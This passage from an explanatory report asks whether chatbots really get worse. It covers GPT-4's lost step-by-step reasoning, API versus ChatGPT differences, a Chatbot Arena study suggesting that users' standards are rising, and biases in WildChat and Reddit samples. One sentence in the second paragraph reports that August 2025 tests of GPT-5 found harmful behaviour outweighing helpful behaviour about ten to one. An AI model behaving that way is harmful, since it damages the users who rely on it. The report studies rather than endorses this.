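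The June version had also largely stopped writing out its reasoning, even when prompted to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back, but a user whose usual prompt had stopped working would reasonably say that GPT-4 had got worse. In July 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that performance might have declined on some tasks, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. None of this showed that the company had weakened the model on purpose.

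Ordinary users can hardly run such a test. Replies vary by chance, so they would need many answers from both versions, and the old one may no longer be available. Researchers have difficulties too, because they usually test models through the programming interface (API) that developers use, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved much worse there than in ChatGPT. They also compared two tests of GPT-5 from August and October 2025, both through the same API and under the same model name. In August, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour by about ten to one, and by October the balance had reversed.

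Users' standards can change as well. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which models they are. Voters can choose the better answer, call it a tie, or reject both. The researchers used only models that had stayed the same throughout, and described a rejection with a simple rule. A voter rejects both answers when

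max(*q*ₐ, *q*ᵦ) < *r*,

where *q*ₐ and *q*ᵦ are the quality the voter sees in each answer and *r* is the lowest quality they will accept. If the answers are worth 6 and 5 out of 10 and the voter's minimum is 5.5, they choose the first. If their minimum later rises to 6.5, they reject both, although neither answer has changed.

Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 1.7 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. In the 14 pairs that voters judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent. Throughout 2024, the stronger model won about the same share of the votes that picked a winner, which suggests that voters could still tell the answers apart but had become harder to please. They may have raised the minimum quality they would accept, or become better at spotting flaws.

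The rise also appeared within individual voters' votes, so newcomers can't explain all of it. However, the researchers identified voters by internet address, which several people can share. They also couldn't see the prompts. They accounted for labels of each prompt's difficulty, but people may have started asking harder questions in ways the labels missed.

When users complain that a chatbot "got worse," its replies may have declined for a different reason than they think, or their standards may have risen. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of negative reviews of a chatbot app, found that reviewers often compared the current version with an earlier one. They had to rely on memory, and they probably remembered the old version's best conversations better than its ordinary ones.

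### Who is missing from these records

WildChat's users had found a free chatbot on a website for AI developers and agreed to make their conversations public, so people who wanted to discuss an illness or a confidential document had good reason to stay away. The 500 conversations also exclude anyone who wrote in another language or never asked for code, and only about 7 percent of WildChat prompts concern coding.

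Reddit's users tend to be young, male, white and educated, and those who join forums about AI are probably more technical than most. Both Reddit studies also left out deleted posts, so they miss people who wrote something personal and later regretted it. A chatbot may have written some of the remaining posts. On r/ChatGPT, one of the topics that grew most was long, poetic prose that appeared to be AI-generated, which is better evidence of the model's style than of the poster's beliefs.

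Public posts also over-represent people with strong feelings. They leave out users who noticed no difference when ChatGPT switched to GPT-5, as well as those who quit without posting about it.
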